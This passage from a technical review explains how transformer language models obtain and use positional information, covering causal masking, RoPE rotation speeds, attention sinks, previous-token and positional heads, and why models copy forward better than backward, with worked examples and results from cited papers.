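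Once the residual stream holds absolute position, a later head can compute offsets. If the query at position $i$ contains $(1, -i)$ and the key at position $j$ contains $(j, 1)$, the dot product of these components is $j - i$. This equals ALiBi's distance penalty with a slope of 1, so a head can compute that penalty even in a model without ALiBi.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore compared attention patterns across trained models and found that the patterns in models without a positional encoding were most similar to those in models using T5's relative scheme. Their models had about 107 million parameters and learned small tasks such as copying and addition. On inputs up to twice the training length, the models without an encoding ranked best overall.

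*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) disputes that the mask works like a positional encoding. When the training data favoured positions at both ends of a sequence, models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned both preferences, while a model with only the mask learned just the one at the beginning. A model that had recovered exact positions should have learned both. This result is compatible with the proof, which is about what weights can express, but it suggests that trained models often learn something less exact than a count.

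### Nearby tokens end up with similar vectors

A model could also get position information from similarities between tokens. Take a head that averages all visible values equally, and suppose the values have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The outputs after $a$ and $b$ visible tokens, with $a < b$, have a dot product proportional to $1/b$ and lengths proportional to $1/\sqrt{a}$ and $1/\sqrt{b}$. Their cosine similarity is therefore

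$$\frac{1/b}{1/\sqrt{ab}} = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

The average of the first 10 tokens has a similarity of 0.95 with the average of the first 11, 0.71 with the average of the first 20 and 0.50 with the average of the first 40. Averages at neighbouring positions are similar because they include mostly the same tokens.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy found this pattern in small six-layer models trained on digit tasks such as addition and reversal (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025). They measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. The token embeddings scored roughly 0.5, about the level of chance. After one layer of causal attention, untrained models scored 0.97 to 0.99, and trained models 0.80 to 0.95. In the last layer, the trained models still scored 0.76 to 0.85. Models without the causal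 mask did not show the pattern.

It also largely disappeared when the initial random weights were ten times larger than usual, probably because attention is then no longer close to an even average. Zuo and colleagues compared similarity with an earlier proposal that models get position from the shrinking size of averaged vectors. They trained probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, so that memorising tokens wouldn't help. Similarity to the last token predicted position better than the spread of a vector's entries in almost every layer. Neither signal was fully accurate, even though the models solved some tasks perfectly. The experiments also don't show that the models use similarity, because Zuo and colleagues never changed it to see what would happen.

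Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, explained the pattern mathematically using a simplified transformer. It has no learned weights or feed-forward network, but it adds each layer's output back to the stream and rescales the result. They proved that, for any query in the second layer, the expected score rises steadily from the first token to the most recent. If the input vectors are unrelated, their formula gives the tenth token a similarity of 0.068 with the first, 0.094 with the fifth and 0.106 with the ninth. These differences are small, but learned weights made the pattern much stronger in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained without an encoding.

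### Why models with RoPE still know absolute position

RoPE models also have a causal mask, so they can get position from the same sources. Song and Zhong measured the size of the average position component relative to the centred activations. On web text, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2, which adds position vectors, and 0.14 for Llama 2, which uses RoPE. Llama 2 has this smaller component even though nothing in its architecture explicitly adds it.

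Kim and colleagues looked for effects of absolute position on the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the scores over 1,000 texts and subtracted the mean for each offset. If only the offset mattered, nothing systematic would remain. From the second layer on, differences of up to about 1 remained, in scores that typically range from −10 to 10.

Even if the scores depended purely on offset, the attention weights would not. Write the score as $f(i-j)$. The weight on token $j$ is then

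$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{e^{f(0)} + e^{f(1)} + \dots + e^{f(i)}}$$

This denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it grows with the query's position. When $f$ is constant, this is the uniform head again. When scores fall with distance, the denominator soon levels off. If $f(d) = -d/2$, a token's weight on itself is 1 at position 0, 0.62 at position 1 and 0.51 at position 2. At position 9 it is 0.396, already close to its limit of 0.393. A head like this can mark the beginning of a text but can't distinguish position 50 from position 100.

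Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, set out to measure how much absolute position leaks into attention despite RoPE. For each head they fitted a regression that predicts attention from the offset alone, with a separate free value for every offset. They then added the positions $i$ and $j$ as predictors and recorded the improvement:

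$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset and positions}} - R^2_{\text{offset only}}$$

The separate values matter because RoPE scores are sums of cosines, which a straight line through the offsets would fit badly. With a straight line, the regression could attribute effects of the offset to absolute position.

Ruscio and colleagues ran the models on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The highest $\Delta R^2$ for any head was 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B, which means that absolute position explained an extra 24% of the variation in that Mistral head. Most heads leaked far less. The average in the Llama model was 0.012, and it was about the same on random tokens, so the leakage doesn't come from the meaning of the text.

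They then removed the causal mask from the trained networks, which they call bidirectional ablation. Every query then attends to all 256 tokens, so the denominator always has the same number of terms. They attributed the leakage this removed to the mask, and the leakage that remained to position information in the residual stream. For this analysis they used the larger Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the average $\Delta R^2$ for some of their ranges of query positions.

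| Query position | Llama, mask on | Llama, mask off | Qwen, mask on | Qwen, mask off | Mistral, mask on | Mistral, mask off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.254 | 0.050 | 0.313 | 0.161 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

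The mask accounts for 49% of the leakage in the first five tokens in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. Little leakage remains after about 25 tokens. One would expect this pattern from a denominator that changes quickly at first and then settles.

The exact shares are less certain than the profile. Calculating them means assuming that the two components add up, which Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true, because removing the mask also changes the activations. In Llama, $\Delta R^2$ was actually higher without the mask for positions 5 to 49, which would make the mask's share negative. The paper also reports that 50–70% of the leakage survives without the mask in every Llama layer, but only 35% in the whole model, which is impossible if both figures use the same measurements.

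It's also unclear what the regression predicts. The paper defines $\Delta R^2$ on scores before the softmax, which don't depend on the softmax denominator. Removing the mask can't change those scores in the first layer, because the inputs are the same, but the paper reports a drop of about half there in Mistral. The reported numbers may therefore come from weights after the softmax.

Ruscio and colleagues traced part of the residual-stream component to the first token. Under the mask, this token attends only to itself, so its activation in every layer depends only on which token it is. Across eight prompts with the same start token, its activations in Llama and Mistral were identical. With the mask off, replacing the start token's embedding with that of a random token cut the leakage that survived in the first five positions by 40%. But without the mask, the first token can attend to other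 tokens, so this isn't a clean test of their explanation.

They couldn't localise the rest. Deleting the single direction that best predicts position reduced average leakage by 3% in Llama-3.2-1B. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8%, less than the 17% from switching off 52 random heads.

### Attention sinks and the start of the text

Attention sinks absorb weight that would not be useful on other tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator so that all of a head's weights can be close to zero.

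The first token is often a start token that the tokenizer inserts before every text, and it is also the only token that can't attend to any other. Moving the start token separates these two properties. Ruscio and colleagues moved it to position 8 and measured the average attention to it in the head that attended to it most, which was 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. They concluded that the attention sink belongs to the token rather than the position, but in Llama, position 0 still received 0.59.

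Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) by swapping the start token with the 16th token in 100 texts. They counted a head as having a sink at a position if the head gave that position more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Model | Heads with a sink at the first position, normal text | Same position, after the swap | 16th position, after the swap |
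|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

When the start token is moved, a sink moves with it, but in both Llama models another sink remains at the first position. Ruscio and colleagues' conclusion fits Mistral much better than Llama. When the start token is left out, 92% of heads in Llama-3.2-3B still have a sink at the first position, compared with only 3% in Mistral.

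Training may explain the difference. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained with a start token always in the first position lost the sink when that token was removed. Models trained without one formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first.

An ordinary first token seems to become a sink because it can attend only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues gave its key the RoPE rotation of a random later position, the sink barely weakened in any of five models. But when they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B. The share also rose in the other models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. They think the sink forms because a token that attends only to itself receives its own value vector unmixed with any others, which later layers turn into an unusually large activation.

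Repeating a single token tests this explanation without changing the attention weights. If every token is the same, mixing the values has no effect, so every position should look like a first position. In Llama-3.2-3B, unusually large activations appeared at all positions, and attention spread out among them. Inserting one different token ended the effect from that point on. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a matching result, in which repeating the first token makes the attention sink disappear in Llama and Mistral models.

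A sink can also help a head count tokens. Suppose a sink's score is 3 points above that of every other token. Its attention weight after $i$ other tokens is $e^3/(e^3+i)$, which is 0.80 after 5 tokens, 0.50 after 20 and 0.17 after 100. As tokens accumulate, the others receive a growing share of the attention, so the head's output changes even if the sink's value vector is close to zero. The sink can also be partway through the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku has heads that use line breaks as sinks, which lets the count restart on every line.

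## Heads that attend to a fixed distance or place

Some heads attend a fixed distance back, whatever the tokens are, and others attend to one fixed place in the text. The most common kind attends to the previous token. These previous-token heads help a model join the pieces of a split word, and induction heads, which copy repeated text, also depend on them.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In 69 of these 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention on average than the token at any other distance. Few of these heads concentrate almost all their attention on the previous token. L3H3, one of the stronger ones, gives it about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, while the same ratio for L4H11 is about a hundred to one.

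### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* plots the learned position vectors of nine GPT-2 models and finds a clear helix in eight and a weaker one in GPT-2 XL.

If position vectors lie on a helix, a previous-token head could work by rotating them. One step along a helix is a small rotation around its axis plus a small shift along it. If the QK circuit rotates the current position's vector back by one step, the result lines up best with the previous position's vector. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that use a similar rotation to compare a character count with a line width.

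The recipe isn't very precise, though. If one turn of the helix takes 500 positions, each step is 0.72°. Ignoring the shift along the axis, the previous token then scores 1 and the token before it scores cos 0.72° = 0.99992. The head would have to multiply these scores by almost 13,000 to make them differ by 1.

In early previous-token heads such as L2H2 and L3H3, the query points in the direction the helix is travelling at the current position, so scores rise steadily from earlier tokens to later ones. Neighbouring scores differ by sin 0.72° = 0.0126, and multiplying by 80 is enough to separate them by about one point. On a circle, very distant tokens would eventually score highly again, but a helix also advances along its axis, which can keep their scores low.

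The causal mask removes all later tokens, which leaves the current token with the highest score. The heads avoid it by giving a lower score to any token that matches the current one. If this penalty is 5 points, the weights in a long text are:

| Token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 − 5 = −5 | 1% |
| One back | −1 | 62% |
| Two back | −2 | 23% |
| Three back | −3 | 8% |

The previous token gets somewhat less than two thirds of the attention, which is close to what L3H3 gives it.

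L4H11 is more precise because it combines the output of at least six of these earlier heads. When researchers gave each group of ten neighbouring tokens in GPT-2 the same averaged position vector, L4H11 still attended to the previous token. But its pattern broke down when they stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers. L4H11 also works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, as one would expect if the earlier heads penalise matching tokens.

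L2H2 and L3H3 also kept working after the input vectors were averaged, so they must have another source of position information. This source is visible when GPT-2 is given a single token repeated 1,024 times. Since the tokens are identical, any differences in the residual stream must come from position. By layer 2 these differences form a second helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape. Early heads that spread their attention evenly seem to build it with the help of the causal mask, much as models without positional encodings do. Averaging this second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head, while doing the same just before L4H11 has little effect.

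### Positional kernels

Most heads respond to both position and content. In a model that adds position vectors, researchers can separate the two by writing the key at position $j$ as $P_j + E_j$, where $P_j$ depends only on position and $E_j$ on the token. The score is then a sum, and the exponential in the softmax turns the sum into a product:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, c_j}{\sum_{m \le i} \pi_m\, c_m}, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot P_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}, \qquad c_j = e^{q_i \cdot E_j/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

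The weights $\pi_j$ are the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, the kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same.

Suppose the kernel gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to tokens one, two and three places back. If the content factors are 1, 1 and 4, the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which normalise to final weights of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. The head attends most to the furthest token, even though its kernel gives the most weight to the nearest.

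The heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small have three kinds of kernel. Heads 3, 4 and 7 concentrate on roughly the last five tokens. Heads 5 and 11 spread their attention almost evenly over the text. The kernels of the other seven heads decay slowly, most over about 50 tokens. Heads 1 and 5 both attend to earlier copies of the current token, but because their kernels differ, head 1 attends only to nearby copies while head 5 attends to copies anywhere in the text.

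The effective number of tokens a kernel covers is $1/\sum_j \pi_j^2$. A kernel that weights $m$ tokens equally gives $m$, and the kernel in the example gives 2.6.

In later layers the separation is only approximate, because the residual stream can also hold positions that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. Researchers estimate $P_j$ there by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which isn't true for the start token. In RoPE models the kernel depends on the query and the key together, so the two factors don't separate as cleanly.

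A kernel can also peak at one fixed place, such as the first position in GPT-2, the usual attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this sink to a learned query bias, a constant vector that a head adds to every query. The first feed-forward network transforms the first token's position vector, and the key matrix maps the result to a key that aligns with the bias. Since every query contains the bias, the first position gets a high score from every later token. This mechanism needs an absolute position vector, so it can't explain the sinks in Llama, which has no such vector.

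### Fast and slow rotation in RoPE models

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, gave the first detailed account of how a trained model uses the pairs of entries that RoPE rotates at different speeds. They proved that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest attention at exactly that distance. The expected score for random queries and keys is zero at every distance, so they also argued against the common view that RoPE is useful because it makes attention fade with distance.

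*Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* constructs a previous-token head by hand. Before RoPE is applied, all keys are equal because the head reads only a part of the residual stream that is the same for every token. The query is the same vector with each pair of entries rotated back by one position, so RoPE aligns it exactly with the previous token's key. The vectors have 64 entries, or 32 pairs, and each pair adds at most $\alpha$ to the score. The previous token therefore scores $32\alpha$, and every other token scores less.

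The fast pairs do most of the work here. If pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m$ per token, the token two places back falls short by

$$\alpha \sum_{m=1}^{32} (1 - \cos\theta_m) \approx 1.08\,\alpha$$

At RoPE's standard rotation speeds, the fastest pair of dimensions accounts for 42% of this gap, and the fastest five pairs together account for 94%. A slow pair hardly rotates from one token to the next, so it can't distinguish neighbouring tokens.

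Barbero and colleagues found this kind of head in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. They measured the average size of each pair of entries in its queries and keys, which limits how much the pair can contribute to the score. Most layers relied on slowly rotating pairs, but in the first layer, heads 5 and 8 made unusual use of the fastest ones. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A head without a positional encoding can't produce either pattern on every text, because its scores are all equal when a text repeats one token.

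Slow pairs suit heads that attend based on content, because the angle of a slow pair barely changes with distance. One Gemma head uses both fast and slow pairs. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The fast pairs seem to detect the distance, and a band of slow pairs seems to keep attention on the start token.

Over a very long text, even the slow pairs turn too far. At the original speeds, the slowest pair makes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens, so a matching token's key can end up pointing away from the query. Llama 3 slows the rotation further. Barbero and colleagues instead trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate at all. This gave a perplexity of 4.441 on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE and 4.859 without any rotation.

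The gain from 4.463 to 4.441 is small. Stopping the fastest quarter of the pairs instead gave 4.459, also slightly better than ordinary RoPE, but it did slightly worse on a second dataset. Previous-token heads therefore don't seem to need the fastest pairs. The fastest remaining pair still turns by about 0.1 radians per token, and a head could make up for the lower speed with larger queries and keys.

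Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, tested whether slowly rotating pairs handle long distances. For many query–key pairs in Llama-2-7B, they calculated how much each rotating pair contributed to the score and used a weighted average to find the centre of those contributions. The centre shifted with distance in only some heads, which they called "Positional Heads". Despite the name, these are unlike previous-token heads and matter mainly for long-range reading. Switching off the top 5% or 10% of them in models adapted to longer texts clearly lowered question-answering scores, while switching off random heads had no significant effect.

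The centre jumped beyond 4,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. Removing the rotation from the calculation eliminated the jump but barely changed the pattern below 4,000 tokens. That suggests the shift at shorter distances comes mostly from the content of the queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues' account implies that a head that has to match distant content would favour slow pairs anyway.

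The weights alone show how sensitive a head can be to distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, compares the QK circuit with and without rotation by a distance $\Delta$:

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\| W_Q^T (R(\Delta) - I) W_K \|^2}{\| W_Q^T W_K \|^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Delta$ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is 0, none of these distances affects the score. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower $\rho$ tended to be stronger induction heads, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. This makes sense because induction heads have to find matching text wherever it is. But $\rho$ measures how much distance could affect a head's scores. Even if $\rho$ is high, distance might not affect them on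 a given text.

### Positional and symbolic scores

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, measure what a head does on a particular text by rearranging the tokens. They call a head positional if the attention scores stay in place when the tokens move, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens.

A head can't be both positional and symbolic unless it attends evenly. Suppose any two positions have scores $a$ and $b$, and their tokens are swapped. The first position keeps the score $a$ if the head is positional, but its score becomes $b$ if the head is symbolic. If the head is both, then $a = b$.

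To measure this, Urrutia and colleagues divide the text into blocks, swap two blocks and compare the average attention to each place before and after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two attention vectors. The symbolic score first reverses the old vector, so it measures whether attention followed the tokens. They average over many swaps and give more weight to those between blocks with very different attention. For a single swap:

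| Head | Attention before | Attention after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.47 |
| Symbolic | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.47 | 1 |
| Even | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

In Gemma-2-2b, heads in early layers scored as mostly positional and heads in late layers as mostly symbolic. The prompts listed 256 people with their favourite colours and then asked about one of them. The scores depended on where the answer was in the list, so they describe only how a head behaves on a given input.

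Scoring each rotating pair separately showed that slow pairs behaved symbolically, much as Barbero and colleagues found, and that moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. The fastest pairs had high positional and symbolic scores, which indicates even attention, whereas Barbero and colleagues found that the fastest pairs produce the sharpest positional heads. The block averaging may explain the difference. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, so averaging over a block can hide a sharp preference for one token.

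### Pure heads in a small trained model

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used the scores to follow heads during training. They trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on each of two tasks. Every input had 17 tokens, and the model had to follow a chain of one to four hops back from the last token.

In the number task, each number is how many tokens to hop back. In "K M C R 3 1 2", the final 2 leads two tokens back to the 3, which leads three tokens back to the answer, M. In the letter task, the second letter of a pair is the first letter of the next pair in the chain. In "a4 b7 c2 db gd", the final "gd" leads to "db", which leads to the answer, "b7".

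At the start of training, the heads attended almost evenly, so both scores were high. The heads then became pure, meaning one score stayed high and the other fell. On both tasks, accuracy peaked only after the heads had become pure. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. The number task needed positional heads to make the hops and symbolic heads to keep the answer in place through the later layers.

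The trained model solves the number example starting from the far end of the chain. In one layer, the head at the 3 attends three tokens back and copies M. The head at the final 2 attends two tokens back, where there is only a number, and copies nothing. In a later layer, the head at the final 2 attends to the same place, which now holds M, and copies it. Longer chains need more positional heads in sequence, which fits the order in which the model learned them, with one-hop problems first and four-hop problems last. In the letter task, the model learned all four chain lengths at nearly the same time, when the last symbolic head formed in layer 11.

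The main evidence linking pure heads to accuracy is timing in two training runs, one for each task. The attention patterns and the geometry of the queries and keys are additional evidence that these heads perform the tasks.

### Looking a chosen number of tokens back

A previous-token head always looks one token back. The number task needs a head whose distance depends on the current token. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a single head with one rotating pair can do this. All keys are the same vector $v$. If the current token is the number $\sigma$, the query is $v$ turned back by $\sigma$ steps of the RoPE angle $\theta$. With $v$ of length 1, the score from position $n$ to position $j$ is

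$$\cos\big((n - j - \sigma)\,\theta\big)$$

This is highest when $j = n - \sigma$, exactly $\sigma$ tokens back.

Take the last token of "K M C R 3 1 2", which is the number 2 at position 7. Let $\theta$ be 40° and $v$ be (1, 0). The query is $v$ turned back by 2 × 40° = 80°, or (0.17, −0.98). RoPE turns it forward by 7 × 40° = 280°, so it ends up at 200°. RoPE turns the key at position $j$ to $40j$ degrees:

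| Position | Token | Angle of key | Angle from query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | 40° | 160° | −0.94 |
| 2 | M | 80° | 120° | −0.50 |
| 3 | C | 120° | 80° | 0.17 |
| 4 | R | 160° | 40° | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 200° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 240° | 40° | 0.77 |
| 7 | 2 | 280° | 80° | 0.17 |

The head gives its highest score to position 5, two tokens back. With these raw scores, the softmax gives position 5 only 26% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by 20, which a head can do with larger queries and keys, raises that share to 98%. If the current token were a 3 instead, the query would start another 40° back and match position 4.

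In layer 1 of the trained model, the keys also point in nearly the same direction, and the queries for different numbers are spread at different angles around them. The first four layers of the number model mainly use pairs that rotate quickly, averaging 0.87 to 1 radian per token. In the letter model, every layer after the first averages less than 0.012 radians per token.

### Why positional heads extend less well to longer inputs

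A rotation of 40° per token repeats every nine tokens, so a query that should match position 15 in a 17-token input would match position 6 equally well. An angle that never repeats exactly avoids perfect ties, but near-ties still appear. Urrutia and colleagues measure how close these are with the discrepancy, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

If we divide the circle into $n$ equal arcs and mark the $n+1$ angles reached after 0, 1, ..., $n$ steps, at least two marks must share an arc. The rotation therefore returns to within $2\pi/n$ radians of its starting angle after the number of steps between those two marks. Since $1 - \cos x \le x^2/2$, the score at that distance is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ below the maximum.

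A slower rotation avoids these repeats but makes neighbours harder to tell apart. To fit 100 tokens into a single turn, $\theta$ can be at most 3.6°, which leaves a gap of only 0.002 between the right token and the next one. The effect appears in an earlier experiment in Urrutia and colleagues' 2025 paper, where a one-head model trained with too small an angle did worst on answers in the middle of the input. A token there can be confused with neighbours on both sides, while a token at either end has neighbours on only one side.

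The symbolic construction uses angles to represent letters. With eight letters, they are 45° apart, and the position rotation only has to be slow enough not to blur them. Its discrepancy is at most $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, where $\omega$ is the angle between letters. With no rotation at all, this bound doesn't shrink with length. At the average speeds in layer 2 of the two trained models, the bounds are:

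| Input length | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 tokens | 0.002 | 0.13 |

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens before the part of the input that contained the answer, which left the hops unchanged. The letter model remained more than 90% accurate up to a length of 850, while the number model barely generalized to longer inputs.

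The result goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the formulas don't fully explain the trained models. For the letter task, the bound falls to zero at about 290 tokens, yet the model still worked at 850. The model probably combines several rotating pairs, which the one-pair construction leaves out. Combining pairs should help positional heads too, because a distance that realigns one pair leaves others misaligned. The hand-built previous-token head has 32 pairs and avoids the repeating problem. So the bound shows why a head that depends on one fast pair fails, but it doesn't set a limit on positional heads in general. Softmax also spreads attention more thinly as inputs get longer, but that affects both kinds of head.

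Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three commercial models with reasoning mode turned off. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
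| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The difference is large, but it is weaker evidence about positional heads than the results from the small models. Urrutia and colleagues included only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, and set no such condition for the number task. Two of the three models already did poorly on the number task with 12 tokens. The number could also be as large as the input length, so longer inputs required counting further back. Keeping the numbers small while adding text, as in the experiment with the trained models, would separate the effect of length from the difficulty of counting back 200 tokens.

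## Why models copy forward better than backward

A head that copies text has to find matching content and then move a fixed distance from it. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copies the token immediately to the right to continue a repeated string, or the one immediately to the left to recite the string in reverse. Pretrained language models are consistently better at copying the token to the right, although a transformer can represent both operations equally well.

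### Two circuits that share a previous-token head

If the pattern in the string "p t k d t" repeats, "k" comes next, because it followed the first "t". Researchers call an attention head that makes this prediction an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and it raises that token's probability.

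The embedding of "k" contains nothing about what came before it, so the induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head writes each token's predecessor into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | none |
| 2 | t | p |
| 3 | k | t |
| 4 | d | k |
| 5 | t | d |

The induction head at position 5 then takes three steps:

1. Its query encodes the current token, "t".
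2. Its keys encode the stored predecessors, so the query matches position 3.
3. Its value carries the token at position 3, "k", to position 5.

The circuit needs two layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a proof that a single layer can't do the same task for every input length unless its size grows with the input.

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, proposed a mirror-image circuit for retrieving the token before a match. Its second head, the anti-induction head, uses the same stored predecessors differently:

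1. Its query encodes the current token, "t".
2. Its keys encode the tokens themselves, so the query matches position 2.
3. Its value carries the predecessor stored at position 2, "p", to position 5.

The stored predecessor is therefore part of the key in induction and part of the value in anti-induction. Position 5 also holds a "t", so the anti-induction head must not match its own position, where it would retrieve "d".

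Induction can also work through positions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Q-composition, in which the first head finds the earlier "t" and writes its position into the residual stream at the current token. The second head then looks for the position after that one. If it looked for the position before the earlier "t" instead, it would copy backward, so this route doesn't obviously favour a direction either.

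### What C-RASP can express

Veitsman and colleagues compared the two directions on ten tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model sees a string and then a query token, and must output the token next to an earlier occurrence of the query. In the copying tasks, it must reproduce the whole string. The table uses "r" as the query.

| Task | String | Left or backward | Right or forward | C-RASP program exists |
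|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, query appears once | c 8 r 5 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Retrieve beside the first copy | c 8 r 5 r 0 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Retrieve beside the last copy | c 8 r 5 r 0 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Copy unique tokens | c 8 r 5 | 5 r 8 c | c 8 r 5 | Yes |
| Copy repeated tokens | c 8 r 5 r 0 | 0 r 5 r 8 c | c 8 r 5 r 0 | No |

C-RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer can do in the same way at any input length. At each position, a program can check which token is there, look back a limited distance, and count the earlier positions that meet some condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results with "and", "or" and "not". The language has no instruction for finding the most recent match, or for looking back a distance that grows with input length.

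Retrieving the token to the right of a unique match takes three steps:

1. At every position, note which token comes immediately before.
2. For every possible pair of tokens, check whether the pair has occurred so far.
3. If the current token is "r", output the token $x$ for which the pair "r$x$" has occurred.

For the token to the left, the program changes only in its last step, where it looks for the pair "$x$r". Veitsman and colleagues proved that, for every task, changing direction does not affect whether a program exists.

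The first copy of a repeated token is also easy to identify, because each position can check whether its token has appeared earlier. The causal mask prevents a position from checking whether its token will appear again. The query comes after all the copies, but the proof shows that no fixed program can use counting to pick out the last one at every input length.

The proof for copying repeated tokens uses a different argument. Suppose one person has the first half of the text and another has the second. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, the two people can solve it together by exchanging only about as much information as a few counts contain. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while a string of 1,000 random letters takes about 4,700 bits.

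*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised model of training, if one of these programs exists for a task, a transformer that learns the task on short inputs will also solve longer ones. The proof covers models with absolute positional encodings or none, but not RoPE. It doesn't establish that transformers must fail to generalise to longer inputs when no program exists, although experiments support this. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 tokens stayed accurate at up to 500 on the formal languages that C-RASP can express, and got steadily worse on the others.

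C-RASP also assumes a fixed set of tokens, so a string of unique tokens can't be longer than the number of tokens in that set. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an extended version, C*-RASP, whose guarantee can cover a growing vocabulary.

### The rightward advantage in Llama and Qwen

Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, each with and without instruction tuning. They used 1,500 strings at each of five lengths: 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each character was one token. Every prompt included worked examples. For retrieval they used 20 prompt templates, some with only examples and others that also stated the rule in English or mathematical notation.

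In every matched pair of tasks, the models retrieved better to the right than to the left and copied better forward than backward. This held for all the models and all five lengths. It also held when the prompt contained only examples, so the models weren't just misunderstanding words like "left". Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the backward tasks, but a clear gap remained.

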